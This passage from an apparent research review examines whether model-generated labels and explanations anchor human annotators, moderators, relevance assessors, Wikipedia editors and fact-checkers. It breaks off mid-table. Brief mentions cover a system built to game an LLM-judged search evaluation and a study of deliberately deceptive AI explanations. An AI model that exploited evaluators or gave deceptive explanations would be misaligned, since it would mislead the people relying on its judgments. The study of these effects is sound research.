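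For "basing decisions on data", the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.36 against the unaided majority and 0.81 against the assisted majority. These scores imply that GPT-4 suggested the theme for 18 excerpts, including all four where the unaided majority had found it, which gives 2 × 4 / (4 + 18), or 0.36. The assisted majority accepted 15 of the 18 suggestions and added the theme to four other excerpts, which gives 2 × 15 / (19 + 18), or 0.81.

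The four additions are odd, since the unaided majority had found no examples outside GPT-4's list. People who saw the theme suggested so often may have begun to understand it more broadly and applied it even where GPT-4 hadn't, but four excerpts are too few to be sure.

Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 across all 20 themes rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when labels made with its help served as the gold standard. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against labels made with its own help. Berzak and colleagues found the same kind of inflation in parser scores, but it was much smaller. The inflation was greatest for "health education and support", where GPT-4 went from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's score did not rise for discussion of life after the pandemic, where it was already 0.81 against the majority label from unaided annotators.

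The measured frequency of a theme can also change even when F1 is respectable. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of bias against homeless people, reports this gap separately for models that code text on their own, because city governments want to know whether a monitoring tool inflates the rate of hostile posts. Label-first coding calls for the same check, which takes little work. A project can code a random sample unaided and compare how often each theme occurs there with how often it occurs in the label-first coding.

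The unaided count is also open to criticism. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) points out that taking the majority label can systematically under-represent the views of minority annotators. If two of five readers had seen an appeal to data in another dozen excerpts, the count would still be four. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have turned such minority readings into majority ones, which is a milder influence than giving every reader a new idea.

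### Do annotators lose their differences?

A study published a year later had similar results. In *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had annotators code English social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought was making matters better or worse. The annotators first worked unaided, then corrected a language model's labels in a second round. They agreed with each other much more in the second round. The frequency of the labels and the combinations in which they appeared also changed significantly.

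The same people annotated in both rounds, so differences between groups can't explain the result. But the fixed order gave them more practice by the second round, as it did in Marcus's experiment. They may have developed shared habits, which would raise agreement and could change how often they used each label, even without a model. Francis and colleagues report that the model's own labels showed no similar shift, so a difference between the comments in the two rounds is an unlikely cause. This doesn't rule out practice, because the model wasn't learning as it labeled. Having half the annotators start with the model's labels would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of seeing those labels.

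Practice can't explain the New York results, where each annotator belonged to only one group. The labels therefore probably caused part of the convergence on housing too, but the design can't show how much. Francis and colleagues call the result an erosion of human subjectivity, but a fixed-order experiment can't support a description that strong.

An experiment with a different kind of label seems to show the opposite. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) studied the annotation of frames, the kinds of scene that words call to mind. For example, "children who started going to school this year" may describe a journey to a building or the start of an education. Five trained annotators worked on 311 sentences from Brazilian television news. They first annotated from scratch, then each corrected the output of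 LOME, a program for labelling frames, on sentences they hadn't seen. The corrected annotations contained a greater variety of frames than those made from scratch and covered about as much of the text.

These results are compatible because the number of categories in a dataset and the disagreement between readers are different kinds of variety. Belcavello and colleagues counted how many different frames appeared in each document and sentence. Only one person annotated each sentence in each version, so the experiment can't show whether two people would have read it differently. If a program suggests the same category to everyone, and few of them would have thought of it themselves, the dataset will contain more categories and less disagreement. For example, the theme "Basing decisions on data" went from nearly absent to common because readers converged on it. The fixed order is a problem here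 too, since annotators may use more frames as they gain experience.

Belcavello and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Rehbein and colleagues that scored frame annotators against a single gold standard. Pre-annotation improved the annotations without changing the kinds of mistakes people made. The annotators worked on sentences chosen to illustrate particular words, and such sentences tend to show the frame clearly. A suggestion can more easily influence an annotator's choice in news reports and recorded conversations.

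### Grading search results

Judging whether a passage answers a search query also takes some interpretation. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained assessors grade passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and researchers use the grades to score search systems. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of producing these grades, with GPT-4o as the model.

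Two of the procedures differed only in whether assessors saw a label. In both, GPT-4o graded the passages first, and assessors received only those it had rated at least 1. One procedure hid the grades from assessors, while the other showed them the passages grouped by grade and told them, for example, that the model had found a group highly relevant.

The researchers compared the assessors' grades with GPT-4o's by using each set to rank 77 search entries on every query. They measured the match between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. When entries were scored on their top 20 results, tau averaged 0.62 with the model's grades hidden and 0.72 with them visible. When entries were scored on how many relevant passages appeared in their top 100, it was 0.87 and 0.88, respectively.

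So there is only weak evidence of anchoring. The assessors chose which queries to judge, and they judged 29 queries with the grades hidden and a different 30 with the grades visible. When Upadhyay and colleagues recalculated the top-20 figures on random subsets of the queries, the ranges for the two procedures overlapped. The assessors also often overruled the model. GPT-4o had rated every passage at least somewhat relevant, but the assessors marked about 24 percent irrelevant when they could see its grades, and about 28 percent when they could not.

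Averaged over all queries, the assessors' ranking of the systems matched GPT-4o's about as closely when they saw its grades as when they didn't. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.87 with visible grades, 0.89 with hidden ones, and 0.89 for assessors who worked without the model. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o's grades could replace human ones for ranking systems, and that adding human review brought no obvious benefit.

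Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that bad systems, which are easy to tell from good ones, inflate this agreement. Among the best 20 systems, tau was only 0.51. They also entered a system built to exploit the evaluation by using GPT-4o to judge and order its results. It ranked fifth by the model's grades and 28th by the human assessors'.

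They then simulated what would happen if every system used the model's grades to reorder its results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when measured against those same grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 against human grades. This is an extreme case because no human reviewed the labels in the simulation. If reviewers saw the model's label first, the inflation in scores would shrink to the extent that they overruled the model, and the New York crowdworkers overruled it much less often than the TREC assessors.

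### Could the model's reading be the better one?

Perhaps people followed the suggestions because the suggestions were good. A crowdworker with 20 themes to consider can easily miss one, and a reminder may help. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, an expert re-examined texts on which the annotators and a language model disagreed. The model had identified several things the annotators had missed. One was an Italian remark meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which counted as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

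Upadhyay and colleagues also give cases in which the model's judgment seems better than the assessor's. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the highest rating to a passage about people of Eastern European descent, but GPT-4o marked it irrelevant. For a query about the Roman general Marius, GPT-4o accepted a set of clues that described him without naming him, but the assessor rejected them. Other cases are less clear. For example, GPT-4o accepted a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs as an answer to a question about disposing of electronic devices, but the assessor didn't.

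A few good catches don't show that a model reads better overall, nor does people's acceptance of its suggestions. Agreement between models is also weak evidence. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an average F1 of 0.62, better than either matched the unaided crowd. The crowd may have been careless, or the two models may tend to interpret text similarly. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) warns that AI coders who agree may be wrong in the same way. A second unaided crowd would have shown how closely people match each other. If two groups of five people match no better than 0.47, then GPT-4's score of 0.47 against the crowd is as good as a human crowd's. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their study similarly had no second assessor for the same queries.

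The New York data could support a better test. If GPT-4 and Llama both helped people notice what was in the excerpts, the two assisted crowds' labels should have become more similar, and GPT-4 should score nearly as well against the Llama-assisted labels as against its own. If the suggestions worked mainly as anchors, each model should score clearly better on the labels made with its help, as each parser did at MIT. Schroeder and colleagues scored each model against the unaided crowd and its own assisted crowd, which can't distinguish these explanations. They have released the annotations, so others could run this test.

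Blind judging, as at MIT, would be more direct. People who know the codebook would compare the assisted and unaided labels wherever they differ and say which is better and why. The community workers who wrote the codebook would be good judges, especially for themes whose names and definitions don't match. The reasons matter because others can check them. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), one researcher rejected the model's category "Professional (dis)engagement" because he thought it misrepresented the participant's continuing commitment to work. Anyone with the interview can look for that commitment. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language and found that people and models both agreed too little to be reliable. It recommends that annotators mark the words that support each label.

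Researchers can also change a text in ways that shouldn't affect its meaning and see whether the model's label changes. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that several models gave high relevance scores, often with high confidence, to passages that didn't meet the searcher's need. The scores could depend heavily on a passage's length and superficial matches in wording. GPT-4o also scored passages more generously than the TREC assessors did, and results like these make it less likely that it did so because it read more deeply. The same test would work for themes. If adding the word "research" to an excerpt makes a model suggest "basing decisions on data" whatever the speaker did, there is little reason to trust the extra examples it finds.

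Some labels can be checked against evidence outside the text. Clarke and Dietz argue that only people with an actual need for information can say whether a search result is useful, so a study could ask the people who typed the queries. (Their own work shows that the model's grades are informative, since reordering results by those grades consistently improved the systems' scores with human assessors.) Interviewers could likewise ask the New York speakers what influenced their decisions about the vaccine. If most of the people behind the 15 additional excerpts had looked at studies or figures before deciding, 19 would be a better count than four. Interviews wouldn't work as well for a theme like "resilience, connection and hope", because the speakers might disagree about what the theme means, just as the annotators do. A researcher who finds no evidence favouring either reading can report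 both counts and say which one people produced after seeing a model's suggestions.

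## Do machine labels change how people judge toxic or hateful posts?

Judgments of toxicity shift easily even when no machine is involved. In late 2022, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, but people were randomly assigned to one of five screen layouts. The table shows the percentage of annotations in which people marked each category.

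| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8 | 59.0 |

Changing only the layout added almost 600 hate speech labels to a total of about 9,000, when the layouts with the lowest and highest figures are compared. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues summarise, annotators also found hate speech in more tweets when the question about it came first (46.6 percent) than when it came second (39.3 percent).

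If rearranging the screen can do this, putting the word "toxic" at the top probably can too. The result also makes machine labels harder to test, because adding a label often means adding a step. Judgment-first review, for example, needs a second stage that label-first review doesn't, so some of the difference between them could come from the layout. A fair trial would change only the label on the screen.

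### A label about the writer's dialect

One early experiment put a machine label beside each tweet that described its dialect rather than its toxicity. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used a statistical model that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. Three separate groups of crowdworkers rated the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw the inferred dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race, based on the same inference.

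The workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English. (The other answers were "maybe" and "no".)

| | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| With dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| With likely race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

People who had the extra information found the tweets less offensive. Of the drops, only the one from 26.9 to 23.2 could easily be due to chance. But the experiment can't show whether people adopt a program's judgment of toxicity, because the program only gave them information about the writer. That information could change how they understood a tweet, since a word that is an insult in one dialect can be a greeting in another.

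The experiment also can't separate the effect of the dialect label from that of the instructions that came with it. Being asked to think about race may have been enough to change the workers' ratings, especially since three-quarters of them were white and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Labeling some tweets with the wrong dialect would have shown how much people relied on the label when it conflicted with the wording.

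Toxicity programs often misjudge these tweets. Perspective, a widely used tool from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent. Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on a popular collection of labelled tweets, which Kern's team later used as the source of its own tweets. The classifier wrongly labelled 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in English associated with white speakers. If reviewers relied on labels like these, the extra mistakes would mostly affect people who write in African American English. These programs date from 2019 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

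### Explanations that contain a verdict

Later experiments mostly showed people a reason rather than a label. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 crowdworkers act as moderators and judge 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. Workers could allow each post, allow it with a warning, or choose one of two stricter responses, the stricter of which was to block it for everyone.

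The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four groups. The first saw only the posts, and the second also saw which people each post targeted. The third saw the posts with explanations by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, and the fourth saw them with explanations that the researchers had written. The explanation of a toxic post named the target and stated the stereotype, for example that women are physically weak. The explanation of a harmless post listed the target as "N/A" and gave a reason, such as that the post contained swearing but no prejudice.

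The table gives the percentage of responses that matched the researchers' own.

| | Easy | Subtly toxic | Harmless but looks toxic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 85.4 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 61.8 |
| Target named | 81.5 | 45.9 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 85.1 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 61.8 |
| Expert's explanation | 84.4 | 51.3 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

The experts' explanations helped on both kinds of hard post and made no real difference on the easy ones. GPT-3.5's explanations didn't help overall. With them, workers gained 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts, as the paper's abstract mentions, but lost 2.1 points on the harmless ones. Any of the three kinds of help raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15, even when the help was only a word or two. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of extra thought, but accuracy did not improve for people who saw only the target.

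GPT-3.5 misjudged four of the ten subtly toxic posts. One was a joke that in Alabama a dating site and an ancestry site are the same website. GPT-3.5 explained it as a joke about two unrelated websites, with no target, and missed the insult about people marrying their relatives. Of the workers who read this explanation, 39.8 percent flagged the post, compared with 55.4 percent of those who read no explanation and 60.0 percent of those who read the expert's.

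A correct explanation could change people's judgments just as much. Some workers saw only a post denying that a transgender woman was a woman, and 39.7 percent of them flagged it, compared with 60.2 percent of those who also saw GPT-3.5's accurate explanation of the post. The researchers chose both posts as illustrations, and each group had only about 110 people, so the typical effect may be smaller.

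However, the averages suggest that the Alabama post was not an isolated case. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the four responses to "toxic" or "not toxic", workers were right about 56.4 percent of the subtly toxic posts with GPT-3.5's explanations and 64.1 percent with the experts'. If the two groups did equally well on the six posts that GPT-3.5 got right, accuracy on the four it got wrong must have been about 19 points lower on average with its explanations than with the experts'. That compares wrong explanations with right ones, so the difference between a wrong explanation and none could be smaller.

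Newer models would probably mislead people less often. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right on eight of the ten subtly toxic posts, compared with six for GPT-3.5. But the remaining mistakes may be just as persuasive, and a better-written wrong explanation might be more persuasive.

### Professional moderators at Snapchat

Wrong explanations seem to have had much less effect on professionals. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts from a public dataset. They saw 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with coloured tags on the words that identified the target and the attack.

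The researchers took the explanations from human annotations because the best program available got about half of its explanations wrong. They included errors to imitate an imperfect program. One post in ten was harmless but came with an explanation of why it broke the rules, and another one in ten was hateful but came with the wrong explanation.

The moderators spent about 18 seconds on each post on average. The tags saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent, while the policy rules saved no time. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts or on the hateful ones with a wrong explanation.

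That is a fairly strong result for the harmless posts, where every explanation implied a false verdict. In each setting, 25 moderators each judged about 80 of these posts, making about 2,000 judgments. If the researchers pooled these judgments in their test, a difference of much more than three points would have been significant. On the Alabama post, judgments with GPT-3.5's explanation and with no explanation differed by almost 16 points.

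One reason may be that the moderators often didn't read the explanations. In a survey afterwards, 80 percent said they looked at the policy rules only when in doubt, and 12 percent ignored them. But 60 percent said they used the tags consistently, so inattention can't be the whole reason. The moderators also knew the policy well and had instructions to judge the post rather than the explanation. And because nine in ten posts did break the rules, moderators may have already expected a violation, so that a false verdict added little to their suspicion.

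Calabrese and colleagues contrast their results with a 2023 experiment by Wang and others, in which wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. They also warn that their accuracy figures compare professional moderators' judgments with crowdsourced labels, which may be wrong.

A program can also change the post itself. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people in South Korea to keep or delete 100 news comments, half of them hateful. Some participants saw comments in which GPT-4o had softened the offensive words, some saw comments with the target hidden, and some saw both changes but could click to reveal the original. A control group saw the original text with the target and the offensive words highlighted. Harmless comments also had highlighted words, so highlighting didn't reveal which comments were hateful.

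The control group rated the hateful comments 3.94 out of 5 for severity on average, while the other groups' averages ranged from 3.56 to 3.66. But the groups didn't differ significantly in the share of hateful comments they deleted, which ranged from 54 percent with targets hidden to 71 percent with both changes and the option to reveal. With only 20 people per group and wide differences between individuals, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points. People never saw a toxicity label, so the lower ratings are a response to milder or less complete text. The results suggest that researchers should measure both severity ratings and deletions, since a label might affect one more than the other.

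### Can a study separate the label from the explanation?

In most of these experiments, the explanation also reveals the machine's label. Someone who reads that a post "implies women are physically weak" can tell that the program labeled it toxic. When people who saw this explanation do better or worse than people who saw nothing, either the label or the reasoning could explain the difference. This ambiguity affects the comparisons with an unaided group in both BiasX and the Snapchat study.

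Comparisons between two kinds of explanation come a little closer to measuring how much a plain "toxic" label changes people's judgments, though neither of the two here measures it. In BiasX, naming a target implied that the post was toxic, and "N/A" implied that it was harmless, so workers who saw only the target had something close to a bare label. They did no better overall than workers who saw nothing. At Snapchat, the policy rule and the tags both implied a violation, but only the tags saved time (1.34 seconds), so the saving must come from how they presented the reason.

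To measure the effect of adding an explanation to the label, researchers would need to add a third group to the usual comparison between people who see the label and people who don't. This group would see the label with an explanation, and the difference between its judgments and those of the label-only group would be the explanation's effect.

*ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which participants judged whether online conversations were toxic. They always saw a label from a group of human annotators. Sometimes they had no machine help, sometimes they also saw an AI system's label, "Toxic" or "Not Toxic", without explanation, and sometimes they saw a list of features, such as explicit insults, that a program had found in the conversation. Comparing the first two conditions measures what a machine label adds to a human one. People who have already seen one opinion may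 pay less attention to another.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which introduces a dataset of hateful posts that combine images and text, reports a direct check for anchoring. Annotators normally saw hints from a model, which labelled and explained the image and the text separately. They then labelled 500 new posts without hints. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, and the paper concludes that the hints had a negligible influence.

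If the hints had pulled everyone strongly toward the same answer, agreement would probably have risen more than it did. But agreement doesn't measure whether answers moved toward the model's, because two annotators who both change from "harmless" to "hateful" agree as much as before. The two conditions also used different posts, and the annotators had already worked with the model's hints, so they could have kept following the model's labeling patterns on posts without hints.

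### Flags on Wikipedia

Wikipedia provides evidence from people who use unexplained labels in real work. The program ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging, a category that includes vandalism and spam as well as abuse. The tool RCFilters then flags edits above certain scores in the list of recent changes: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging".

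TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied the flags on 23 Wikipedia language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Because flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, they compared only edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold on either side. Edits just above and just below the threshold are about equally likely to be damaging, but only those above it get the flag. If the share that other editors undo ("revert") jumps at the threshold, the flag is the likely cause.

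The share of edits reverted within 48 hours jumped from about 6 to 17 percent at the "maybe damaging" threshold and from about 25 to 47 percent at "likely damaging". It rose less at "very likely damaging", from about 73 to 80 percent. On some editions, bots automatically revert edits above that last threshold, so part of the rise there may not involve human judgment.

The effect also depended on who had made the edit. The table gives the estimated percentage of edits reverted just below and just above the two lower thresholds. (All these estimates are for English Wikipedia.)

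| | Maybe damaging: below | Above | Likely damaging: below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered editors | 13.5 | 19.2 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| Registered editors | 4.6 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 44.5 |

Without a flag, people reverted edits by unregistered editors two to three times as often as edits with similar scores by registered editors. With a flag, the gap shrank, mostly because people became much more likely to revert registered editors' edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues see this as evidence that flags can make moderation fairer by exposing bad edits from people who would otherwise get the benefit of the doubt.

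At the "maybe damaging" threshold, however, a flag widened the gap between editors with and without a profile page. Registered editors can create one, and not having one is a sign of a newcomer. A flag raised the share of reverted edits from 5.6 to 18.1 percent for editors without a profile page, but only from 4.0 to 7.4 percent for editors with one. ORES was also somewhat biased against both unregistered editors and those without a profile page, so treating equal scores equally isn't necessarily fair.

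To find out whether the extra reverts were mistakes, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third person undid them. Among reverted edits by unregistered editors, this share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08 to 2.81 percent. They interpret the fall as evidence that flags reduce false positives. But flags also greatly increased the number of reverts, so by their estimates the number later undone rose from about 10 to about 14 per 1,000 edits by unregistered editors. The third person may also have seen the flag and become less willing to defend the edit, in which case the number of undone reverts would understate the number of mistakes.

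Relying on the flags can be sensible even though the jumps are arbitrary, because a reviewer who sees only a colour can't tell when a flagged edit barely crossed the threshold or when an unflagged one is almost as suspicious. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest ranking edits by score instead, as another Wikipedia tool does, so that scrutiny rises gradually with risk.

### Attention or judgment?

The Wikipedia study isolates the label's effect from that of any explanation, but it doesn't show whether the label changes how many edits people look at or how they judge them. To revert an edit, someone must notice it and then decide that it is bad. Suppose people look at 20 of every 100 edits just below the "maybe damaging" threshold and revert 28 percent of those, or about six. If the flag makes them look at 60 of every 100 and they judge as before, they will revert about 17. They will also revert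 about 17 if they still look at only 20 but become harsher and revert 84 percent of them, so the revert records would look the same in both cases.

The flags probably work largely by drawing attention to edits, as they are meant to. That would also explain why they made less difference for unregistered editors, whom people were already watching. But people may also read flagged edits more harshly. In the label-first experiments on themes and grammar, everyone had to judge every text, so the labels could not change which texts people looked at.

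Records of which edits people opened would help show whether a flag makes them judge more harshly, but wouldn't be conclusive. People probably open the unflagged edits that look suspicious. A flag would lead them to open some less suspicious edits too, which could lower the share of opened edits they revert even if the flag made them harsher.

A better test would give reviewers a fixed list of edits, require a decision on each, and hide the flag on a random half. Reviewers would have to open every edit, so unopened edits could not explain a difference in reverts. The flag could still affect how carefully they read each edit. A reviewer who sees an orange flag may read the whole paragraph, check its source, find a real fault, and revert an edit they would otherwise have skimmed and approved.

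## Do people adopt a fact-checking model's verdict when it is wrong?

A reader who doubts a model's verdict on a factual claim can often look up the answer, which is harder for toxicity or the theme of an interview. In a typical fact-checking experiment, people read a claim or headline and see a model's verdict, sometimes with its reasons or sources. They then say whether the claim is true or whether they would share it. The researchers know the right answer, so they can look separately at the claims the model got wrong.

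Many of these studies measure discernment, which is the percentage of true items a person believes minus the percentage of false items they believe. Someone who believes 60 percent of true headlines and 25 percent of false ones has a discernment of 35 points. Someone who believes everything or nothing scores zero. A tool that makes people equally more suspicious of true and false news therefore doesn't improve discernment. Researchers calculate discernment in sharing the same way, from what people say they would share.

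In 2018, Nguyen and others tested a fact-checking system that combined automated search and machine learning with the user's own knowledge. A related system, described in *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* (2022), finds news articles about a claim, estimates how far each supports it and how reputable its publisher is, and uses these estimates to predict a verdict. According to *Believe it or not* (Jude, 2020), a student's summary of the 2018 work, people in three randomised experiments tended to trust the model too much, which could lower their accuracy. Wang (2020), in notes with the same title, adds that people's error rate rose significantly when the system was wrong.

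### Forty headlines and ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some people said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each of these groups, a control group saw only the headlines, a second group also saw an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 below each headline, a third could click a button to see that answer, and a fourth saw fact checks written by people.

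ChatGPT judged false headlines much more accurately than true ones. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. The table shows the difference in discernment from the control group, in percentage points.

| | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
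| ChatGPT's answer optional | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Human fact check shown | +18.1 | +9.0 |

Only the differences for human fact checks were statistically significant. The paper's title refers to results for particular headlines. People who always saw ChatGPT's answer were 12.8 points less likely than the control group to believe the four true headlines it called false, and 9.1 points more likely to believe the two false headlines it was unsure about.

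These six headlines account for most of the 4.5-point drop in belief discernment. The four true ones are a fifth of all true headlines, so they lower discernment by about 2.6 points. The two false ones are a tenth of all false headlines and lower it by another 0.9 points.

Wrong verdicts changed some people's minds, but a net shift of 13 people in 100 is far from everyone adopting them. Surprisingly, the 18 correct "false" verdicts had no significant effect on belief. Perhaps people already doubted most of those headlines, so the verdicts could not lower belief much further. If so, a "false" verdict would lower belief most when the headline is true, because more people believe it to begin with.

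The effect of "unsure" is harder to explain. ChatGPT labelled most of the false headlines as false, so people may have taken "unsure" as a sign that the other two might be true. Because there were only two, their content could also explain the effect.

The human fact checks differed from ChatGPT's answers in several ways besides their source, so the comparison doesn't prove that people trust other people more than machines. The human fact checks were right about all 40 headlines, whereas ChatGPT gave a definite correct answer on 21. They also opened with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, and they commented on the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues collected the human fact-check data between March and June 2024, at reviewers' request, and compared it with a control group from March 2023. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to these two groups, and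 those in 2024 had had another year to learn which headlines were true. Most of the benefit of the human fact checks came from a 15.6-point rise in belief in true headlines. ChatGPT had few chances to produce the same benefit because it had confirmed only three of those headlines.

### People who choose to look

In the optional group, when ChatGPT correctly called a false headline false, people who clicked to see its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't click. This is probably because people clicked on headlines they already found plausible, or because those who clicked a lot were more trusting to begin with, rather than because reading "false" made them believe the headline.

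The second explanation probably matters a great deal, because clicking was mostly habitual. About half the participants opened an average of 37 of the 40 answers, while the rest opened seven or eight. Comparing headlines with and without a click is therefore largely a comparison of people who usually click with people who usually don't. The same problem affects the finding that people were 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines after clicking, whatever ChatGPT had said about them.

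Participants were randomly assigned to be offered the button, so the fair comparison is between everyone who was offered it and the control group. In that comparison, offering the button barely changed discernment. Reading the answers could still have an effect that this comparison misses, because many people read few of them, and helpful and harmful answers could cancel out.

Outside experiments, readers also choose when to consult a model. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser tool for checking the claims in a data-heavy article. Some started with the AI's answer and confirmed it by hand, some started with the data and used the AI as a supplement, and some used both together. If people who know more about the topic tend to start with the data, a simple comparison of these groups would make starting with the data look better than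 it is.

### Search results or an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared a model's explanation with the material a search engine would provide. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, judged 20 claims each. Crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool other people, and half the claims were true.

One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw GPT-3.5's short explanation, based on the same paragraphs, of why the claim was true or false. A fourth group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last group saw two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. When GPT-3.5 gave a single explanation, its verdict was right on 78 percent of the claims.

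The table gives people's accuracy in percent, depending on whether that verdict was right.

| What people saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |

Over all claims, people scored 74 percent with the explanation, 73 percent with the paragraphs and 59 percent with neither. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, people agreed with it 65 percent of the time. People who saw only the claim gave the same wrong answer 51 percent of the time, so the explanation accounts for about 14 points of that agreement.

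The 14-point figure is rough because each group made only about 70 judgments on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The spread between participants implies a standard error of about eight points. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports a similar figure: people were 14 points less accurate with deliberately deceptive explanations of news headlines than with no feedback. That experiment tested persuasion rather than the effect of ordinary mistakes.

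People said they had accepted wrong explanations because they knew nothing about the topic or because the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted Wikipedia. In about 41 percent of the cases where people rejected a wrong explanation, they did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled false a claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A newer model would probably contradict itself less, which would make it right more often but would also remove the clue that people relied on most to catch its mistakes.

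### Arguments for both sides

Explanations for both sides raised people's accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent where the ordinary explanation was right. Because GPT-3.5 was right on most claims, the loss outweighed the gain, and overall accuracy works out to about 69 percent.

People often judged which side argued better, and GPT-3.5 could produce a good argument for a falsehood by inventing facts. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. The explanation against it gave his correct rank, fifth, but the one in favour repeated that he ranked third, so a reader without another source can't tell which number to believe.

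Other attempts to show both sides have done no better. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Borah and others in which people made more mistakes about rumours and headlines when they also saw a model's statements for and against them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, included a display with two AI arguments, one that a sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. This neither helped nor hurt significantly. The display had twice as much text as any other, and the model had no training in arguing both sides, so people may have ignored much of the text.

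### Taking the verdict away

The DeepMind researchers mainly wanted to find out which parts of a model's output help people check facts. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotes, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences.

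Jain and colleagues measured the model's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and calculating the share of valid answers that matched the most common one. They then focused on the 280 sentences where this share was 62 percent or lower. The model was right on only 60.5 percent of these, so they are the sentences that most need a human check.

Each rater worked with one of ten displays, and about 72 people used each. All raters, including those without AI help, could search the web themselves. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the displays. (The other two figures in the last row imply the 45.)

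| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
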